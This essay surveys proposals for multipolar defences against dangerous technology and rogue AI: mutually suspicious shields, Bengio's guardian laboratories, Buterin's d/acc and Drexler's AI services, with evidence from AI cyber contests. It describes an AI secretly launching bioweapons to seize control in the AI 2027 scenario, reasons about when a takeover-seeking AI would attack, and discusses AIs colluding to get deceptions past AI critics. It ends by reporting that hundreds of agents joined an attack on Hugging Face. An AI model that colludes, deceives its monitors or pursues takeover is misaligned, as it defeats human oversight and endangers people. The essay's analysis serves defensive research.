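Each operator would run sensors and defensive machines that watch for dangerous uses of technology and monitor the other operators' machines. The Foresight Institute proposal calls for a "mutually suspicious" network, so that nobody has to assume any part of it is incorruptible. It doesn't specify who the operators would be, though most of its examples are countries.

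Suppose ten countries take part, and sensors in a laboratory detect someone making a pathogen on an agreed list. The sensors send an alert, and defensive machines destroy the pathogen. If the host country blocks the machines to protect its own laboratory, or uses its machines to wreck a rival's factory, the other nine together shut down its part of the network. Any country planning an attack would expect to face nine opponents. The hope is that this would prevent both a takeover and an unrestrained arms race.

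The sensors would collect data in encrypted form and reveal it only when it met criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. The proposal borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about it. With similar cryptographic tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, an operator might prove that its sensors had followed the criteria without disclosing what they had recorded.

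Agreeing on what counts as a violation would be difficult. In 2011, two laboratories identified a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists do such research to prepare for pandemics, but a shield would have trouble telling it from a weapons programme. The paper doesn't list violations. It suggests that people study new technologies in simulation before anyone can build them, and that many scientists contribute to the judgement rather than one central agency making it.

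Once the operators agreed on the rules, they would publish the code, test it and switch on all the shields at the same time. The paper compares this to Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers check every transaction, so that users need not trust any one of them. But a computer can check a transaction from the data alone, whereas a shield relies on sensors that could be fed false evidence. Blockchain developers call this the "oracle problem". The paper treats it as pressing only after all the other problems are solved. That seems to underestimate the problem, because faked evidence could make a shield attack innocent people on its first day.

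They also want every machine able to kill people to carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera. To establish the principle, they would accept a long initial delay, perhaps 20 years, before the footage is released, even though many of the officials responsible for a wrongful killing would have retired by then. Negotiators could try to shorten the delay later.

### What changes from the 1986 plan

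Drexler expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming advantage and use it to develop the shield in safety. The multipolar version works only if nobody has such an advantage, since an operator with well over half the world's capability could defeat all the others. Dividing capability this way reduces the danger of a single ruler, but it removes the year of undisturbed work in which Drexler's engineers would have tested the shield. Rivals would have to do that work together, or separately while watching one another.

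The new plan also rests on a broader principle. Drexler mainly wanted to stop replicators, whereas Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, a revised online version of the book, makes voluntary interaction the general standard. She argues that nobody should choose for everyone, because people disagree about what a good future would be and artificial minds may want things very alien to humans. Since people usually agree only to dealings they expect to benefit from, voluntary dealings should tend to make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

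The principle of voluntary interaction works well when a deal affects only the people who make it. But two people who voluntarily trade a deadly virus put everyone else in more danger. Someone building a replicator alone has not yet forced anything on anyone, but a shield that waited until they did would be useless. The operators therefore need a separate rule about how much risk one person may impose on others. People also could not opt out of the shield, as with Freitas's monitors.

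Drexler had already suggested that rivals inspect a shield's design before relying on it. In the multipolar version, inspection is continuous and the inspectors have their own machines. This guards better against an operator that passes its first inspection and builds weapons afterwards. But every government would have to allow its rivals' sensors into its laboratories and military bases, where they would also be useful for ordinary spying.

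### Starting without a first strike

The most dangerous period would come before the shields were in place, and designing them in advance makes it worse. If several countries have finished designs and need only the tools to build them, the first to get the tools could deploy a whole system before the others have started. This would give the others the motive to strike first that Gubrud described. Switching on all the shields at once would remove that motive, but each country would have to be sure that no other had started early. "We have no simple answer to this problem," the Foresight Institute authors write.

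The strongest countries also have the least reason to join. The authors say the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power to create a balanced world. A country able to build a surveillance network that respects privacy could also build an equally powerful one that doesn't. The authors admit a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. They would try anyway, because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive in some form, and a version that nobody designed to be fair would have no internal controls. But if people could still prevent robotic enforcement, building a shield would help bring about what the authors fear.

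In the meantime, they hope that defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists will keep power spread out. Their examples give only modest support. They cite the nuclear-sharing arrangement that includes Turkey, Germany and Italy, but the United States keeps control of the warheads, so this pact has a dominant leader. They also cite British merchants who were losing trade and pressed for peace with the American colonies, but the war happened anyway. They note that the balance of power that followed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 lasted for centuries before it collapsed, but those centuries included many large wars. Countries recovered from those wars, whereas one war fought with replicators might destroy everyone.

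### Colluding operators and fast attacks

Operators could also join forces to break the rules. In the ten-country example, suppose each country has a tenth of the total strength. The table shows the largest coalition the remaining countries could overpower, depending on how much strength it takes to overcome a defender.

| Strength needed to overcome one unit of defence | Largest coalition the others could stop |
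|---|---|
| Just over 1 unit | 4 countries |
| 3 units | 2 countries |
| More than 9 units | None, so even a single rogue country would be safe from the rest |

Drexler wanted defence to be much easier than attack, but in a multipolar system that would also protect an operator that went rogue from being corrected by the others. Countries are also unequal, so a pact between the two strongest might defeat everyone else even if defence and attack were evenly matched. If AI systems ran the shields, they might collude or share the same errors.

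Speed is another problem for any group that has to agree before it acts. A replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds, as in Freitas's estimate, would multiply 64-fold in ten minutes and about 70 billion-fold in an hour. Operators could not vote in that time, so they would have to agree on rules in advance, let the nearest machines act at once, and review the action afterwards. This should work for attacks that the rules anticipate. But an operator could also invoke its emergency powers on a pretext, and the damage might be permanent by the time the others had reviewed the evidence.

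The paper's own history of nuclear weapons gives a reason to worry about automatic responses. In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. According to the paper, nobody should rely on such luck. But a machine following an agreed rule might have launched missiles in response. Rules that permit a machine to destroy a suspected replicator are therefore easier to defend than rules that permit it to strike back at a country.

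*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law, while hostile AI can break it. For example, a defender needs permission to enter a private computer network that an attacker can break into. Governments could authorize emergency access in advance, but this would give a corrupt operator more power to abuse.

### Privacy when nobody can see inside

Nuclear tests are large and easy to detect, and few people have private reasons to do anything that resembles one. Biotechnology and nanotechnology use small laboratories and general-purpose equipment, so the sensors would have to observe far more of ordinary life. The Foresight Institute authors concede that people may not be able to keep their homes as "privacy fortresses".

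One response would be to let everyone see everything, but the paper rejects this because the people best able to analyse so much information would gain power over the rest. Encrypted sensors avoid that problem but make some abuses harder to detect. Operators can see when another operator's robots attack somebody, but not when that operator secretly copies people's medical records. To detect the copying, they would have to inspect the inside of a system designed to keep its contents hidden. Advances in cryptography might make this possible, but the paper describes it as the hard part of the design.

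They also give a discouraging example of a suitable design being rejected. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), worked on ThinThread, a prototype that would decrypt data about a person only after a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The agency preferred a more intrusive system, so it cancelled ThinThread and eventually adopted one without those protections. A shield's operators might be tempted in the same way. They would also control the list of violations and could later add activities that merely annoyed them.

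### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody has built a shield against replicators, but automated systems already find and repair flaws in software. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested how well these systems work without human help in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

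The organisers took real open-source programs, including some important to infrastructure and health care, and planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so the language models could not simply remember the answers. The teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

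A system could earn up to two points for producing an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for writing a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. It could also earn points for judging whether a security warning was genuine and for grouping related findings into one report. Late answers earned fewer points, and so did systems that submitted many wrong answers.

The main results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

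| Result | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found that nobody had planted | 1 | 18 |

Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, gave 77% and 61% for the final because the organisers had first counted 70 planted flaws. They also listed patches for 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched.

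Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. A "task" could be any of the four kinds of answer, so $152 isn't the price of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure includes a lot of duplicated work, since seven teams worked on the same problems.

The planted flaws were also not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues could find 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, which means running a program on altered inputs until it malfunctions. The best team won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running. One large program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and this unexpected demand probably disabled two of the other leading systems. Those two came from different companies and had very different designs. Drexler hoped that such diversity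 would prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

Some patches did harm that the automatic tests missed. When Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler AI agents on the planted flaws, experts found that 38% to 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% were wrong. One faulty patch stopped a crash in an image library but changed the colours at the edges of pictures. Others hid the symptom and left the cause in place. This is a mild version of Joy's worry that a shield might damage what it protects. The agents in that comparison used a language model from early 2025, so current systems may well do better, but tests can still miss mistakes in their patches.

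### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 2026, finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic is describing its own product, but outside security firms did most of the checking of its open-source results. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as rated.

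Repairs lagged far behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source programs, and they had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But it also says that several maintainers were overloaded and that some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest, but the contest measured only how long a machine took to submit a patch. A maintainer also has to understand the report, check that the patch breaks nothing else and release it.

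Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that they didn't need volunteers to act for them. Operators of a multipolar shield would often lack this advantage, because an operator that detected a threat in another country would need somebody there to accept its evidence and act.

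Until a patch reaches users, the knowledge that helps a defender would also help an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Drexler expected a similar dangerous interval between the first assemblers and the first working shield.

### Defenders first

Developers have tried to get through this interval by giving their strongest cyber capabilities to selected defenders before anyone else. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced in June that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules.

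OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company would watch how the model performed and then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

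That next step may be a small one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model made for vetted defenders, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for the public model and 2% for the version available through Daybreak Blue. If OpenAI restricts Astra in the same way, most defenders in the programme will get little more help with such work than the public does.

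OpenAI authorised this arrangement itself. It wrote the safety rules, decided that Astra had reached the threshold and chose the testers, and it will decide when to widen access. OpenAI says that advanced models should help defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. It promises to work with governments, safety institutes and civil society, but this gives none of them a veto. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome because, according to Fortune, it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

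There is still a good case for the choice. An immediate general release would have helped criminals before many organisations could patch their systems, and withholding the model from everyone would have left the flaws in place for another developer's model to find. The cost of access could have excluded poorer defenders, but OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other help for people who protect services such as water and electricity. Keeping the testers' identities secret may also be sensible, because thieves could use a public list to work out where to look for the tools.

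The weakness is that outsiders cannot check how OpenAI selects recipients. A regulator could examine the list in confidence, and an appeals process could help an organisation that OpenAI had wrongly refused. Other governments have a further concern, because the American government attacks computer networks as well as defending them, and a tool that finds flaws is useful for both. The Chinese government might see a restricted release that includes the American government as closer to Drexler's leading force than to a shared shield. OpenAI's arrangement does not require recipients to let rivals inspect how they use the tool, as mutual inspection would.

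Vetting can also fail. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that open-source communities had long assumed contributors were benevolent, until someone using the name Jia Tan tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool that many Linux systems include. Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Anyone could have inspected the published files, but the backdoor was discovered only because a Microsoft engineer noticed a small delay in logins in 2024 and investigated.

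### Bodies cannot be restored from a backup

Software gives its defenders unusual advantages. A developer can test a patch on a copy, send it to millions of machines and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Owners can restore damaged files from a backup. DARPA's contestants also had the complete source code of the programs they were defending. Nobody has comparable instructions for a forest or a human immune system, or an exact copy of either to test a repair on.

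*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* makes a related distinction between software and physical security. Language models and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its designers specified, might make hacking prohibitively hard. Physical things cannot be perfectly secure, because walls are made of ordinary matter, which even a fairly weak laser can cut through. Secure software would help protect a shield's controls, but it wouldn't stop someone from destroying the shield's sensors or releasing a pathogen where there were no sensors.

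DARPA's contest also had no attackers. The planted flaws did not change, and the systems did not have to defend their patches against one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could let systems attack their rivals' patches, which would more closely test a multipolar shield. Success in software might still not be enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that attackers could defeat the whole defence by winning in any one field sufficient for a takeover. If defenders had a 95% chance of holding out in each of three independent fields, such as computing, biology and physical infrastructure, their chance of doing so in all three would be about 86%.

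Vaccines are perhaps the closest thing to a patch for the body. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first large vaccination campaigns in Europe and North America began only in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, so faster design would have saved very little. If a vaccine turns out to have a harmful side effect, doctors can stop giving it but cannot remove it from people who have already had it.

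## Guardians run by many laboratories and countries: Bengio, Buterin and Drexler's later work

A shield with many operators still needs people to build its AI, and those people could misuse it or lose control of it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed that they work in a network of independent laboratories in several democracies. The laboratories would build AI to defend people against "rogue" AIs, which he defined as powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not any human intended them to.

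Bengio wanted regulation first and called the network a "Plan B". He expected regulation to leave gaps, because some countries would have weak rules, criminals would ignore the rules, and companies and armies would cut corners to beat their rivals. People might then face an attacker more intelligent than themselves, and he thought they would need a helper that was also more intelligent than they were. He admitted that nobody knew how to guarantee that the helper would not go rogue too.

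### How the laboratories would be governed

Each laboratory would be a nonprofit whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs. It would be independent of any government, although governments would provide most of its money. The governments would negotiate the funding together so that no country could attach its own conditions. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

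A multilateral umbrella organisation would set safety standards and coordinate the work, and might pool computing power and some of the funding. It would also work with a body representing every country, including those outside the network. Bengio suggested a link to the United Nations, partly to stop a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of poorer ones.

He had practical reasons for keeping companies and governments at a distance. A company's investors would want it to expand its market share, so it would hide its discoveries from competitors. It would also have a reason to build AIs that act on their own, because these have more commercial uses than safer ones that don't. A government might use the AI against other countries or its political opponents.

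The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret so attackers could not design around them. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio described this as classified research shared only within the network. The laboratories would pass on safe and useful by-products, such as medical advances, to universities and industry.

Bengio assumed that rogue AIs would probably come from the latest published research, so a secretive network could stay ahead of them. That assumption looks weaker now that the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. A rogue AI might come from one of these companies, and the network would then have to match unpublished work by organisations with much larger budgets.

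Bengio's plan in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* depends on avoiding a single point of failure. If democracy collapsed in one member country, the others would have comparable AI. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the rest would already have its discoveries and could oppose the rogue with several AIs at least as capable.

If six laboratories had equally strong AIs and one AI went rogue, the other five would together have five times its strength. That should be enough to stop it unless attacking is more than five times as easy as defending. But the laboratories would stay equal only by sharing what they learned; otherwise, one might pull far ahead. Sharing would also make their AIs more alike, so if all six adopted a training method with a hidden flaw, they might all fail together.

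Bengio wanted "coopetition", in which the laboratories compete slightly and build on one another's progress. He didn't say which discoveries they should share. They could perhaps exchange reports of attacks and failed safety tests while keeping their training data and methods separate. But a laboratory that made a major advance in capability would still have to choose between sharing it, which would make the laboratories' systems more alike, and withholding it, which would leave the others behind.

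Bengio limited the network to democracies because he thought dictators made worse decisions about risk. He compared a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on the single most likely explanation of its data, and democratic debate to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible explanation by its probability. The comparison is too favorable to democracies, since voters and parliaments can also be confidently wrong, but a free press and an opposition give them more chances to notice their mistakes.

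### Bengio's work since 2025

In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". Like the network's defenders, which were meant to be more intelligent than the attackers, a Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would explain the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would propose possible explanations for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their output.

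People could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be extremely low for a busy agent. If an agent took a million actions a day and the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, as many as 100 harmful actions could get through each day. A limit of one in a billion would reduce that to about one every 1,000 days, but only if the Scientist AI could estimate such tiny probabilities accurately.

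If the Scientist AI works, it would change the 2023 plan, because the people running a defensive laboratory would no longer need to trust a powerful agent that might turn on them. But a guardrail restrains only the agents whose operators install it. The network of laboratories would still be needed to stop agents that criminals or careless companies run without one, though the Scientist AI would make its tools safer. LawZero is a single organisation that started mainly with philanthropic money, so it does not yet have the public funding or international checks that Bengio wanted in 2023.

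### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would rely less on special laboratories. In a November 2023 essay, he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack and preferring those that work without a central authority. He had in mind physical defences, protection from disease, secure computers and tools that help people recognise false information. The "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

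Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, writes that Buterin's essay combines ideas people often see as conflicting, and is not solely a call to stop, slow down or go faster. Buterin argued that freedom does better where defence is easy, citing mountainous Switzerland. One country is little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because people who can protect themselves need a powerful protector less.

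In January 2025, Buterin updated the idea and, as Bitcoinist reported, called for liability rules and other safeguards as well as defensive technology. He also described a fallback in case these were not enough. Large AI chips would run only if they received digital signatures every week from three international bodies. By withholding the signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

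This control is surprisingly centralised for a decentralised plan. Buterin tried to limit the danger by making the signatures apply to every chip or to none, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. They could still stop all large-scale AI, including any that was defending people.

### Whether one AI could overpower a defended world

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. It secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then activates the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

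In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

Many of Buterin's proposed biological defences work outside the body, unlike vaccines. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean indoor air. Sensors could detect unfamiliar viruses, and quick tests could detect infections in people within hours. As an illustration, he supposes that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

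He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold for the reduction and says it would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so a tenfold cut would not quite be enough. The result also depends on how much transmission happens in places with clean air. The table uses his figures for quarantine and immunity, and the assumption that a disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person.

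| Share of transmission in places with clean air | Total reduction | New infections per measles case (15 without defences) | New infections per case of the original COVID-19 virus (3 without defences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 11 times | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 7 times | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Partial adoption could therefore stop many diseases but not the most contagious ones, so an attacker would choose or design a highly contagious pathogen. Buterin concedes that a biological war against an advanced AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an already powerful AI with a lot to lose from attacking.

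How well deterrence works depends on what the AI expects if it doesn't attack. If it valued living alongside people at 80% of the value of complete control, and saw no value in defeat, it would attack only when it thought its chance of success was above 80%. But the AI that Yudkowsky imagined in his debate with Hanson would attack if it had more than a 1% chance of winning, because it valued a takeover 100 times as much as trade. Deterrence would be weaker still against an AI that expected people to switch it off soon.

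Buterin says his defences would also depend on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security and be independent of Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack all their systems at once, or to persuade people that they don't need defences.

He is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. Once everybody has excellent tools for finding software flaws, he expects developers to find every serious one before they release a program. His evidence includes a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, but it comes from an AI-compiled survey and deserves little weight. His better argument concerns the consistency of AI 2027, which imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code for a few vital systems, he says, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful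 as the scenario claims. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing show how dangerous the period before everybody has such tools could be.

Each person would have an AI on their own device that worked only for them and helped them resist manipulation. Buterin gives the example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages for scams and rumours without sending them elsewhere. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser nearly as capable as the persuader. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such tools within a few years, and suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

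The main weakness in Buterin's reply concerns who would build these defences. In the scenario, the best AIs have already joined forces, so people would have to ask them, or weaker systems, to build the protection. The coalition could make faulty sensors or never develop the one that mattered. Buterin's argument works only if another strong AI has stayed out of the coalition.

Buterin accepts that his argument is speculative, but says the same of AI 2027. He thinks people can influence whether the leading AI can overpower everyone else. He would still slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced chips, and he supports alignment research and rules that make AI companies more open about their work. But he thinks a race to put one well-meaning country ahead would increase the danger, and that opposition to openly released models may do so too. His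 reason is that if one AI is far ahead and its goals turn out to be wrong, nobody will be able to resist it.

Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. Societies can't always protect people this way. Dressing everybody in body armour would be impractical, so they reduce murder mainly by catching murderers. But they prevent cholera by cleaning the water, and airborne disease may be more like cholera.

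### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) challenges the idea that a superintelligent guardian has to be a single agent. He argues that researchers wrongly modelled advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker with goals. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. Together they could do any work a superintelligence could, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing a plan for the world.

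He described how people might organise such systems in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. If a city wanted to protect itself from airborne disease, several AI models would compete to design a system of filters and criticise one another's designs. People would choose a plan with help from AI advisers that competed to point out its problems. Specialised agents would then buy and install the equipment, while other systems checked the budget, the schedule and compliance with the law. People could change the plan at any time.

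Drexler says that large human organisations already work much like this, without needing any employee to be a genius with unlimited authority. His November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* supports the same view by arguing that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds shaped by evolution, the only kind they knew before AI.

Incompetent or malicious people might use even obedient AI to build something dangerous, so Drexler still wants what he calls "stable defense". He would develop it through contests like those he proposed in 1986, but with AI systems devising and countering military strategies in sealed simulations. The defenders would also move first and could assemble large physical resources before a dangerous AI existed.

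His scheme keeps people in charge of important choices, but a defence against a fast cyberattack would have to act within seconds. People would therefore need to approve emergency rules in advance, as the operators of a multipolar shield would.

### Turchin's four classes

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which make sure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. It divides the global solutions into four classes, mainly by how many AI systems would eventually exist. The table adds other writers' proposals.

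| Class | How it would prevent disaster | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | People ban dangerous AI or block access to something it needs, such as chips | Joy's relinquishment, MIRI's agreement |
| One AI | The first powerful AI, or one worldwide system, prevents dangerous rivals | The Sysop, the AI Nanny, Drexler's services |
| Many AIs | A network of AIs is strong enough to restrain any member that goes rogue | Bengio's laboratories, Buterin's defences, multipolar shields |
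| Humans inside AI | Enhanced people, or models of human minds, control the AI or form part of it | The links between brains and computers that Buterin discussed in 2023 |

Drexler's services are an odd match for the Sysop, but Turchin and colleagues group the two because they regard the services as one medium that spreads everywhere, like a market or the scientific community. Such a medium would not need to conquer anyone, since people would adopt it voluntarily. They distinguish it from a true network of AIs, which in their view would coordinate its goals more closely.

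They also see two ways the medium could fail. One agent might learn to improve itself faster than the system around it. Operators might also turn limited tools into agents because agents are more efficient, as the writer Gwern Branwen has argued. Either change could turn Drexler's services into the kind of ruler he wanted to avoid, so the classification is less strange than it first appears.

### How far ahead the leader is

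All three proposals need several AI systems of roughly similar strength. Among released models, competition is close. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, for about a year from March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

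A new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one, so the leading developer changes less often than these figures suggest. In Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later with GPT-5.2 Pro and set higher scores in March and April 2026. But the margins were small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, compared with 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty in each score was many times this difference.

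The gaps between countries are wider. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI puts the usual lag for open models, which anyone can download, at about four months. But when the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had achieved a higher score seven months earlier.

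These figures are a problem for Bengio's network. He expected that if democracy failed in one member country, the others would have comparable AI, but at present a coalition without the United States would have none of the leading models. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would help only if the host countries controlled the equipment and could still use it after a dispute with its American supplier.

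Close competition might also end once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose the leading company automates its research seven weeks before its nearest rival, and this makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 70 weeks at its old pace. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds and for a lag of seven months.

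| Speed of automated research | Leader's gain if the rival is 7 weeks behind | Leader's gain if the rival is 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 7 weeks of ordinary progress | 7 months |
| 3 times faster | 5 months | 21 months |
| 10 times faster | 16 months | nearly 6 years |
| 30 times faster | 4 years | more than 17 years |

The rival is still only seven weeks or seven months behind, but the leader can do far more in that time. If each advance speeds up the next, the gap will grow further. Chip shortages and slow experiments would limit that growth, as would leaks through spies, published papers and researchers who change jobs. Hanson expected such leaks to keep AI projects close together.

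The index may also be misleading because it mostly measures released models. A company could use a much better one internally without disclosing it. Equal test scores also would not show that two companies had equal access to computing power, factories or soldiers. The evidence partly supports the hope for several comparable guardians, but mainly for the years before automated research takes off.

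### Models that make the same mistakes

Several equal AIs protect people well only if they don't all fail in the same way. Drexler's bridge example showed how much protection can be lost to a shared fault, and researchers have now measured such faults in language models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two sets of test results and a task in which models assessed job applicants. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

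Some of the agreement probably comes from convincing wrong answers that could also mislead people. But the study also found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it.

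This could harm a network of guardians. Suppose three AIs from different countries try to identify who launched a cyberattack, and only one is right. If the other two blame different countries, the vote is split and people know they need to investigate. If they blame the same country, they outvote the correct AI and might start a war with an innocent state. If the 60% figure applied here, the two would blame the same country more often than different ones.

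These studies used ordinary test questions, so they don't show how often models would miss the same attack. They also concern honest mistakes rather than deliberate cooperation. Still, they weaken the hope that using several companies' models will provide independent checks. Developers train their systems on much of the same public text, often with similar methods. To get real diversity, a network might have to support unusual designs that are somewhat less accurate but fail in different ways.

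### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another would also fail if they agreed to deceive people. In his 2019 report, a 2022 essay and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can arrange the systems to make collusion very difficult. He says that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
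|---|---|
| Only a few AIs need to take part | Many need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing jobs |
| Any two can communicate freely | They can communicate only through a few narrow channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes one decision and sees little of the others |
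| They all understand the situation | They lack shared knowledge of it |

Many of the conditions on the right are useful anyway. Engineers already want several designs to choose from and different critics to find faults in them. They can give each system only the information its task requires, and run a fixed model that keeps no memory between questions. Such a system could not easily identify possible partners or predict whether they would keep a bargain.

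If 20 AI critics each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a deception, it will get past all of them about 12% of the time. If the critics are copies that always make the same choice, it will get past them 90% of the time. Drexler accepts that copies may collude, and says people should often treat them as a single source of information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

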